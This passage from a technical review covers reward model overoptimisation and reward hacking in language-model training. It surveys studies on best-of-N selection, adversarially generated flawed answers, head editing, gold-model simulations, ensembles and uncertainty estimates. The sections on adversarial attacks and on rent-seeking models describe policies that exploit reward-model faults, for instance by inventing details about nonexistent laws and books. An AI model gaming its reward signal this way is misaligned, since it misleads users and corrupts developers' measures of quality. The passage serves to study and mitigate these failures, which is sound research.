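Two things probably limited the damage from a wider spread on wrong answers. First, the crossover can lie beyond 8,192 samples when the spreads are similar. Second, a wide spread may consist mostly of low scores, and an unusually low score never causes best-of-N to select an answer. On GSM8K, the Qwen-based models' scores for wrong answers stretch further down than up, so the standard deviation overstates the danger. On MATH problems answered by Pythia 12B, the standard deviation understates the danger, because the two spreads are almost equal but the upper tail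 is longer relative to the lower one for wrong answers than for correct ones.

The scores are often not Gaussian. For Pythia's wrong answers, a Gaussian passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in only 23% of cases with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 9% with the Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter model. A skewed Gaussian fitted considerably better.

### One billion parameters against three billion

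An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They built one from Llama 3.2 1B and the other from Llama 3.2 3B, and trained both on the same automatically labelled steps. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table shows how often each model selected a right answer on MATH-500, where a single sample was right 29.4% of the time.

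| N | 1B reward model | 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| 32 | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| 64 | 36.3% | 41.9% |

After N = 16, the 1-billion model seems to have stopped improving, while the 3-billion model gained another three points. Zhang and colleagues describe the smaller model's decline as severe reward hacking and put it at about two points, but their table shows a fall of 0.7 points, which is within the variation they report across five random seeds. On the easier GSM8K problems, neither model declined noticeably.

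Because the training data and model family were the same, this is better evidence for an effect of size than any comparison between public reward models. However, it covers only two sizes in one family, up to 64 samples. A larger reward model can also stop improving with more samples. When a stronger language model wrote the solutions, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained by the same method scored 70.4% at both N = 8 and N = 64.

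### Deliberately flawed answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two lawyers prepared the questions and good answers, GPT-5 mini rewrote each answer to add one fault, and law students checked the results. The flawed answers had almost exactly the same average length as the good ones, so a reward model could not score well or badly just by favouring short or long answers. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark of instruction following.

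The faults fall into five broad groups: false signs of authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a different question, and good style covering poor content. Eight reward models scored the 967 test pairs.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Good answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 74.2% |
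| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3 | 8 | 71.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 79.9% |

Larger models tend to do better here, with a rank correlation of about 0.63 between size and score. Within the InternLM2 family, going from 1.8 to 20 billion parameters added ten points. But the two 3-billion-parameter models, both built on Llama 3.2, are almost nine points apart, and the two 8-billion-parameter models are 12 points apart. Developers' choices of data and training method can evidently matter as much as a large increase in size.

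InternLM2-20B scores lower on average than the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, but in Liu and colleagues' table it leads each of them on six of the 13 subcategories, trails on five and ties on two. This contradicts their statement that it did worse than both on most subcategories. Averages also hide large weaknesses. On one subcategory, GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

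Skywork-Llama-3.1, the best of the eight models on RewardHackBench, is also one of the six with a negative result on Python in Gui and colleagues' audit. It also did poorly on code in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which used the hard set of RM-Bench, an earlier benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style. It scored the better answer higher in only 33% of the code pairs, and seven of the eight models were below 50% on these pairs.

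Constructed pairs can show that a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, but not how often a language model would write one. If one answer in ten has a given fault, a sample of 64 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one answer with that fault. If one in a million has it, the chance is less than one in 10,000. A reward model that fails on many rare faults could therefore be safer under best-of-64 than one that fails on a single common fault, despite scoring lower on the benchmark. To be selected from a real sample, a flawed answer also has to outscore every other candidate, whereas in RewardHackBench it only has to outscore one good answer.

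### Editing the reward head

Liu and colleagues used some of their pairs to repair the same eight models without retraining them. Their method, HARVE, changes only the weights w of each model's linear head.

For each reward model, they chose the three or four professional subcategories where it did worst on the training pairs. Within each subcategory, they took the pairs that the model ordered wrongly, subtracted the good answer's features from the flawed answer's, and averaged the differences. This gave one direction in feature space per subcategory, pointing from good answers towards flawed ones that the model overrated. The edit then changes how the head weights those directions:

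w_new = w − αPw

The matrix P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the directions, so Pw is the part of the head that responds to them. Setting α = 1 removes that part. Larger values reverse it, so features that raised the score now lower it. Liu and colleagues selected values from 1.1 to 2.5, so every repaired model penalises these features to some degree.

Based on the figures in the paper's results table, the edit raised the share of correctly ordered pairs in the chosen subcategories by an average of 24 points, though the text gives 21.1. Fine-tuning on a mixture of general data and the same training pairs raised it by about seven points. The text also reports that every model improved on the remaining subcategories, but in the table three of the eight models got worse, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

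These results suggest that for such faults, the backbone already computes features that separate good answers from flawed ones, but the head weights them incorrectly. Averaging several linear heads would correct this only if the heads weighted those features differently.

Seven of the eight models also improved on the hard set of RM-Bench, one of them by 21 points. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this check is not fully independent. They did not use the edited models for best-of-N or reinforcement learning, which might expose other faults that the edit left.

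### Searching for a reward model's faults

Researchers can train a language model to find flawed answers instead of writing them by hand. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a target reward model. The attacking model received a high reward for answers that the target scored above its average for the prompt but a second reward model scored very low. The researchers used the second model's low score as a sign that the answer was actually bad.

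The attacks targeted three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the worse of two answers the higher score. The table compares these attacks with ordinary overoptimisation, in which a language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score for three times the best number of steps.

| Target | Success by human judgment, trained attack | Success by human judgment, overoptimisation |
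|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Nemotron-70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-340B | 79% | 18% |

Each target overrated a different kind of plainly defective text. The attack success rate falls as model size increases, but the last two figures are too close to tell apart with about 50 answers each, and the targets also differ in training and family. Even the largest model was easy to attack. For Nemotron-70B, the success rate was 83% when people judged the answers but 24% when Llama 3.1 405B did, so model judges may overlook some of the faults that the targets miss.

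In the comparison with overoptimisation, training only for a high score produced far fewer successful attacks than searching for disagreement between two reward models, which gives some idea of how often ordinary training reaches such answers. Skywork-Gemma-27B also had no negative result in Gui and colleagues' audit, although every human-judged attack on it succeeded. A reward model can therefore have serious faults that ordinary sampling seldom exposes.

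Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer labeled as better than an attacking one. They retrained the model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the language models trained with the reward model worse, perhaps because the attacking answers were too similar.

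The repaired 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for one with conventional training. But in reinforcement learning with the repaired model, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The repair made the reward model much more reliable but barely changed its average accuracy, so a developer comparing RewardBench scores would have had almost no reason to prefer it. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the repair raised peak quality only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline.

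The method can't find answers that both reward models overrate. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, but this is weak evidence that the two share few faults, because Nemotron-70B was the second model in the attack on Nemotron-340B, and that search rejected any answer that Nemotron-70B also scored highly. Two rounds of repair took 672 hours of computing on A100 GPUs, three times as much as conventional training of a reward model and a language model together.

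## Simulations with a stand-in for human judgment

Most requests to a chat assistant, unlike coding or arithmetic problems, have no answer that can be checked automatically. Tests of strong selection need thousands of graded answers per prompt, which makes human graders too expensive. Many researchers therefore use a gold reward model, usually a large one trained on real human preferences, and treat its scores as the true quality of the answers.

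The simulation has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.
2. Researchers train smaller reward models on these labels.
3. They run best-of-N or reinforcement learning with a smaller reward model's scores.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

Overoptimisation then shows up as a fall in the gold score as selection gets stronger.

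### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton developed this method at OpenAI in 2022. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. The smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the language model usually had 1.2 billion. The researchers left out two even smaller reward models because they ordered pairs barely better than chance.

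They shifted the gold scores so that the original language model averaged 0, and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1. They then plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Using the square root makes the start of the best-of-N curve nearly straight, because the highest of N Gaussian scores grows roughly like √(2 log N).

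The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000. When they then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the original data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* plots the coefficients but does not list their values, so the example below uses invented ones. Both reward models have α = 0.8.

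| N | KL (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.20 | Gold score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) With β = 0.20, the peak is 0.80 at N = 147. Cutting β by a quarter, to 0.15, raises the peak to 1.07 and moves it to about N = 3,300. The two reward models differ by only 0.03 at N = 4 but by 0.50 at N = 60,000, so a test with few samples would hardly distinguish them.

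The reinforcement learning curve peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1.01 at a KL of 16 nats. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak to 28 nats and raises it to 1.19.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute α partly to random error in the scores, which weakens selection but does not necessarily make the gold score fall. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as very long ones, for which a pattern the reward model learned no longer holds. The formulas describe only the range tested. Both eventually predict an unlimited loss, which is impossible if quality has a lower bound.

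### Reward model size, data and validation loss

In best-of-N, both coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. With both methods, β fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more selection pressure.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons gave much better results.

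Gao, Schulman and Hilton also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. Validation loss is the training loss averaged over held-out pairs, so it is closely related to average accuracy. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at N = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this hypothesis.

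Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise in best-of-N, while others with lower losses did. The two findings are compatible if average loss can distinguish a poor reward model from a much better one but can't distinguish between nearly equal models. Comparisons between designs often involve nearly equal models.

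The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the reward model's own score instead of KL, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. In this setup, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

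### Ensembles of five reward models

Coste and colleagues used the same method to test ensembles. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

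In ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models trained on clean labels, all three ways of combining the scores (the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty) raised the final best-of-N gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. Overoptimisation was hard to produce with clean labels, even at N = 12,500. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

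These percentages may overstate the improvement a user would notice. The gold model scored the noisy-label ensemble's answer higher than the single model's on only about 58% of prompts, and the win rates for the three rules were within 0.5 points of each other. The table gives this win rate for ensembles of different sizes, all with noisy labels.

| Members and method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
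| 7M, best-of-N | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44M, best-of-N | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3B, best-of-N | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7M, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The penalty's advantage over the mean is larger in PPO (7 to 8 points) than in best-of-N (0.4 to 3.6 points). This may be because the penalty limits how far PPO moves towards answers on which the members disagree. When PPO maximised the mean under noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

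In PPO, neither the minimum nor the penalty completely stopped overoptimisation on its own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly reduced the final gold score. Runs remained stable when extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. Ensembles also helped when there was 35% label noise.

Adding a fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Ensembling also provided gains beyond those from larger reward models and more data. Even when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model, the minimum and the penalty beat a single reward model. A developer with a good large backbone may therefore still gain from training several copies, although each copy adds to the compute needed for scoring.

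### Three heads against three full models

Ahmed and colleagues asked whether several heads on one backbone could replace a full ensemble. They used Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 billion parameters for the language model and reward models and 6.7 billion for the gold model. A quarter of the preference labels were wrong. They ran PPO with a single reward model, with the minimum of three separate reward models, and with the minimum of three linear heads on a shared backbone, using three seeds for each.

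The single model overoptimised. The three heads avoided the decline in gold score and reached about the same score as the three separate models, while using much less memory and training time.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a backbone, because the two designs had different amounts of training. Ahmed and colleagues trained the multi-head model for one pass over the preference data and each separate model for three. Separate models trained for only one pass failed to prevent overoptimisation. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the shared design may cope better with features that the data leave undetermined, but they did not test this. They also used only three members, saying that earlier work had found no benefit from a fourth or fifth, although Coste and colleagues had found that a fourth usually helped.

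Their success is consistent with a loss at the top of the ranking for averaged heads, such as the one reported for the five-head model. The mean of linear heads is also a linear head, while the minimum can reverse the direction in which training pushes the answers. Suppose that three heads start with equal scores, and that each extra paragraph of padding changes those scores by +3, +2 and −1. Each paragraph raises the mean by 1.33, so PPO trained on the mean keeps adding padding, but it lowers the minimum by 1, so PPO trained on the minimum stops. If the third head also rewarded padding, the minimum would rise too and would no longer discourage padding.

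Ahmed and colleagues did not run PPO on the mean of their three heads, so their result supports taking the minimum across heads but is not evidence that extra heads help when a developer averages them.

### Linear heads against LoRA adapters

The best evidence for averaged heads comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose shared-backbone ensemble beat a single reward model in best-of-N sampling. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and AlpacaFarm data, but judged responses with GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model.

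They also ran PPO with five seeds per design. Three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models did not fit in memory during PPO, which is a practical reason to share a backbone. Of the designs that did fit, the ensemble with a LoRA adapter for each member had the highest win rates. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded out of 10, it averaged 4.35 (± 0.12), compared with 4.20 (± 0.10) for linear heads. That difference is small relative to the uncertainty. The table with these scores also has a row for the separate models, but it is unclear what that row measures, since PPO could not be run with them.

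The adapters may not account for all of the higher score. LoRA members that trained only adapters and heads from the start did poorly, so the researchers first trained the whole shared backbone on AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences, then the adapters and heads on its human preferences. The linear-head model used both datasets without this division. Finishing on human data could have improved the LoRA ensemble even if its members' errors were no more varied. A fair test would train both designs on the same data in the same order.

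### Repeats with current models

The general pattern still holds with models four years newer, but some of the details have changed. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the original experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples.

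That peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The original study had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. The argument for this rule is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if quality is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best of those is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this bound by only 38%. A KL limit of K gives a second bound, σ√(2K), and the lower of the two applies.

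The theory assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to every other's, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise to new answers, so the good fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it. The shape is also uncertain, because for the smallest reward model √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted that model's results slightly better. Growth is slow in either case, so making a reward model withstand stronger selection through extra preference data alone would take a lot of it.

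*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain on a reward model's score did not appear in the gold score. The language models and reward models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The gold score was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. In best-of-64, the share of the gain missing from the gold score fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

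The backbone had a large effect on average accuracy. With 20,000 training pairs, the Qwen reward model ordered 86.6% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 79.7% for Llama. The researchers then cut the Qwen model's training data to 3,000 pairs to match Llama's accuracy, and ran reinforcement learning against a Qwen and a Llama reward model that were each 79.8% accurate.

The two reward models were equally accurate, and in this case they were also exploited to a similar degree. With the two reward models, the unconfirmed share of the gain was 41% and 43% for the Qwen language model, and 61% and 66% for the Llama one. But the resulting faults were very different, which could not be seen from the accuracy scores. Language models trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97 to 100% of test questions. Those trained against the Llama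 reward model did so in only 17 to 30%, but left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

The gold score in these runs levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their use of a KL penalty, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton left out of their main runs. Training past the plateau is still wasted, and the invented details show that a serious fault can go unnoticed while the gold score holds steady.

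One of their results goes against the earlier success of the minimum. Rewarding the lower of the Qwen and Llama scores made answers longer, and two outside judges preferred the final answers to the original model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the Qwen reward model alone. The ensemble had only two members and two training runs, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the minimum from that of adding the Llama model, which has its own faults. Still, the result shows that combining different model families and taking a cautious score doesn't guarantee better answers.

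The curves also apply beyond reward models with a scoring head. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods' GPT-4 win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that act as judges. Across 16 configurations, each doubling in size of either the judge or the trained model was associated with a fitted gain of more than 100 Elo points in peak gold rating. But the same evaluator chose and rated the checkpoints, and the fit includes no repeated training runs.

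### Errors in the gold model

The oldest of these simulations used reward models far smaller than those developers use now, and even the 2026 simulations went no higher than 4 billion parameters. Scaling up is difficult because the gold model has to be more capable than the reward models it labels for, and there may be no suitable gold model for the strongest reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold model for its smaller reward models, but GPT-4.1 Nano for those with about 3 billion parameters.

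A gold model also has faults. Gao, Schulman and Hilton print the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10 the answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At N = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The simulation therefore counts the extra selection as an improvement, even though "A sponge" is the correct answer.

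As with GPT-4's grades, the gold model's errors matter most when the reward models under test share them, and here the reward models learn those errors from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, selection produces longer and longer ones, both scores rise, and the result looks like an improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their method can't capture the gap between the labels and what people want. The risk of shared errors is probably greater when the gold model and the smaller models come from the same pretrained family, as in their experiment and that of Ahmed and colleagues.

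Outside judges provide a partial check on the gold models. Wang and colleagues' two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of pairs, but judges from two other model families agreed with the combined gold score on only 85 to 87%. Some of that difference may come from errors the two gold models share.

Random mistakes in the gold model have the opposite effect, making an ensemble look worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise with variance τ² in the gold score adds τ² to every measured variance and covariance of the members' errors. Three members whose true errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent models. With τ² = 0.5, their measured correlation is 0.67 and they appear to be worth only 1.29. Measuring the errors against two gold models and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements removes the distortion, but only if the gold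 models' own errors are independent.

These simulations probably overstate how much ensembles help with human data. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which favours no particular kind of answer. But human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident or lengthy text, and every member of an ensemble can learn those mistakes.

The sample answers in Coste and colleagues' paper show that a language model with a good gold score can still make large factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model trained against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport is "a major hub". The one trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied answer, of the kind the researchers count as a strong result, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is actually about 14 miles south.

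## Whether uncertainty estimates track error

Coste and colleagues' variance penalty lowers an answer's score when the members of an ensemble disagree about it. This improves selection only if the members disagree more about overrated answers than about good ones. The same condition applies to any reward model that outputs an uncertainty along with its score. If the uncertainty is the same for every answer to a prompt, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and best-of-N picks the same answer as it would without the penalty.

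### Noisy labels and missing data

A reward model's uncertainty about a comparison can arise because raters disagree, as they might about two equally good poems, or because the training data contain few similar answers. More labels would help only in the second case.

An ensemble can separate these two causes. Let p be one member's probability that answer A beats answer B, and code a rater's choice as 1 or 0. The variance of that choice then splits into two parts:

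total variance = variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p)

If each member of an ensemble predicts a probability p, the variance of p across members reflects missing data, and the average of p(1 − p) reflects noise. When two members both predict 0.5, missing data contribute 0 and noise contributes 0.25. When they predict 0.1 and 0.9, missing data contribute 0.16 and noise contributes 0.09. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so an output of 0.5 from a single reward model doesn't show which case applies.

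Selection goes wrong mainly where the reward model has little training data. There, the model can score an answer far too high, and a search through hundreds of candidates tends to find such answers. Disagreement about which of two good poems is better does no harm, because either is a good choice. Label noise still matters indirectly, because a reward model needs more data to average it out. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to produce in their simulations until they reversed a quarter of the labels.

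Neither part of the variance reflects consistent mistakes by raters. If raters reliably prefer longer answers, the labels agree and the data are plentiful, so both parts are small even though every ensemble member's score is wrong.

### How reward models estimate uncertainty

**Spread of heads.** With K heads that give scores r₁ to r_K and a mean score r̄, the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

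u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

The variance estimate is rough when there are few reward heads. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives its relative error as √(2/(K − 1)) for K heads, which is 71% for five heads and 32% for 20. A penalty based on this variance favours answers on which the heads agree by chance.

**Mean and variance.** A head can output a mean μ and a variance s² for each answer. The model then treats the score itself as random, and its predicted preference is

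P(A preferred to B) = average of 1/(1 + e^−(μ_A − μ_B + ε)), with ε Gaussian of variance s_A² + s_B²

A larger variance moves the predicted probability towards one half. A gap of 2 between the means gives 88% without noise and about 73% if the two variances add up to 8. A gap of 1 without noise also gives 73%, so only an answer's results across many comparisons can separate its mean from its variance. The variance describes scatter in raters' choices. The head has to extrapolate both μ and s² for an unfamiliar answer, and it can get both wrong.

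**Quantiles.** Some heads predict several points of a distribution, such as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For a target t and a prediction q of the quantile τ, the loss is

τ × max(0, t − q) + (1 − τ) × max(0, q − t)

At τ = 0.1, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Training therefore lowers q until only a tenth of the targets fall below it, and a developer can use this low quantile as a cautious score. The loss needs numerical targets. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* describes a process reward model whose target for a partial solution is the fraction of attempts to complete it that reach the right answer. Like a predicted variance, the quantiles describe scatter in the training targets.

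**Bayesian linear head.** This design has one head but treats its weights as uncertain. Training finds the best weights, and the Laplace approximation then represents the other plausible weights by a Gaussian centred on them. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. For a linear head, the matrix H measures that steepness:

H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

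Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair, λ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero, and w is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model gives both answers similar scores. For example, suppose a head with two features is trained on 1,000 pairs whose answers differ by 1 only in feature one, and 10 pairs whose answers differ by 1 only in feature two. With λ = 1 and every w set to 1, the uncertainty is 0.03 for an answer with features (1, 0) and 0.30 for one with features (0, 1).

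*RewardUQ* sets every w to 1 to save computation. On a frozen backbone, u then depends only on which answers the training pairs contain, so reversing every label would not change u.

**Bayesian adapter.** *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter. The formula is the same except that the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter's weights replaces z. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to the head's weights is z. The adapter version also covers uncertainty about how fine-tuning should have changed the backbone.

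A head can also output a confidence directly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a head with one output for preference and one for confidence, mainly so that a reward model can adapt to example comparisons in its prompt. The paper's theorem implies that, for a given number of examples, the confidence that minimises the training loss is the same for every pair. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would be equally confident about familiar and unfamiliar answers, so this output is a poor guide to gaps in the training data.

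### From a variance to a lower score

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a penalty from the usual training objective, score − β × KL. It imagines an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of an answer's score r with a worse one, at a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst case the adversary can achieve is

effective score = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) )

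If r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). The effective score approaches the mean as β grows large and the minimum as β approaches zero. Coste and colleagues' three rules are therefore versions of one formula, with different assumptions about how wrong the scores might be.

The Gaussian version can be much too harsh. The table applies both versions to five members that score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1.

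| β | Exact effective score | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −4.20 |

At β = 0.25, the Gaussian version gives a score far below that of any member. The derivation also assumes σ² is correct. If an answer's true variance is four times the estimate, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Best-of-N has no β, so developers have to set the penalty's weight by experiment.

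### Disagreement among members tuned from one model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models predicts error. They trained the ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, starting from pretrained models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained model but had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on its own random half of the data.

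To measure each error, they trained an "oracle" reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from the oracle's predictions. For each test pair, they compared the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities with the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

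The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. If errors and disagreements were roughly Gaussian after rescaling, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement contained about 25% of the worst tenth of errors, compared with 10% for pairs chosen at random. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore miss most of the large errors and lower the scores of many accurately judged answers.

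Yet the ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, for instance, raters preferred it about 70% of the time. A reward model's predictions can therefore reflect how often it errs without identifying which comparisons it gets wrong.

Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. At each step they drew 16 at random and labelled the one that seemed most informative, up to 4,096 in total. None of their selection methods clearly beat random choice. They suspect that picking the comparisons with predictions closest to 50% failed because it favoured those on which raters were split.

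They attribute the weak correlation to ensemble members staying too similar when they are tuned from one pretrained model. They did not test this with separately pretrained models, but later work found that ensembles of such models are more robust, which fits the explanation. The study covers only summarisation, and it measures errors against an oracle that may share some of the members' mistakes.

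### Four methods compared in *RewardUQ*

Later reward models are larger and use better backbones. *RewardUQ* compared four methods on the same data. Two kept the backbone frozen and added either 20 small neural heads or a Bayesian linear head. The third used eight LoRA adapters. The fourth used a language model whose preferences imply a score, and ran it 20 times with different random units switched off (dropout). The backbones were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion that were already trained as reward models. The adapter and dropout methods were tested only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters. Training used three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and the final test was RewardBench.

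The comparison counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

score = CT / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

A is the accuracy, CT is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and correct, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A model with 80% accuracy that is confident and correct on 40% of pairs and confident and wrong on 2% scores 0.42. If the share of confident mistakes rises to 6%, the score drops to 0.31.

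The Bayesian head did best in most settings but trailed the 20 heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better on Skywork models than on general ones, where the adapters and dropout beat them. Larger backbones raised the score, but by less and less. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. It presents these comparisons in charts without listing the values.

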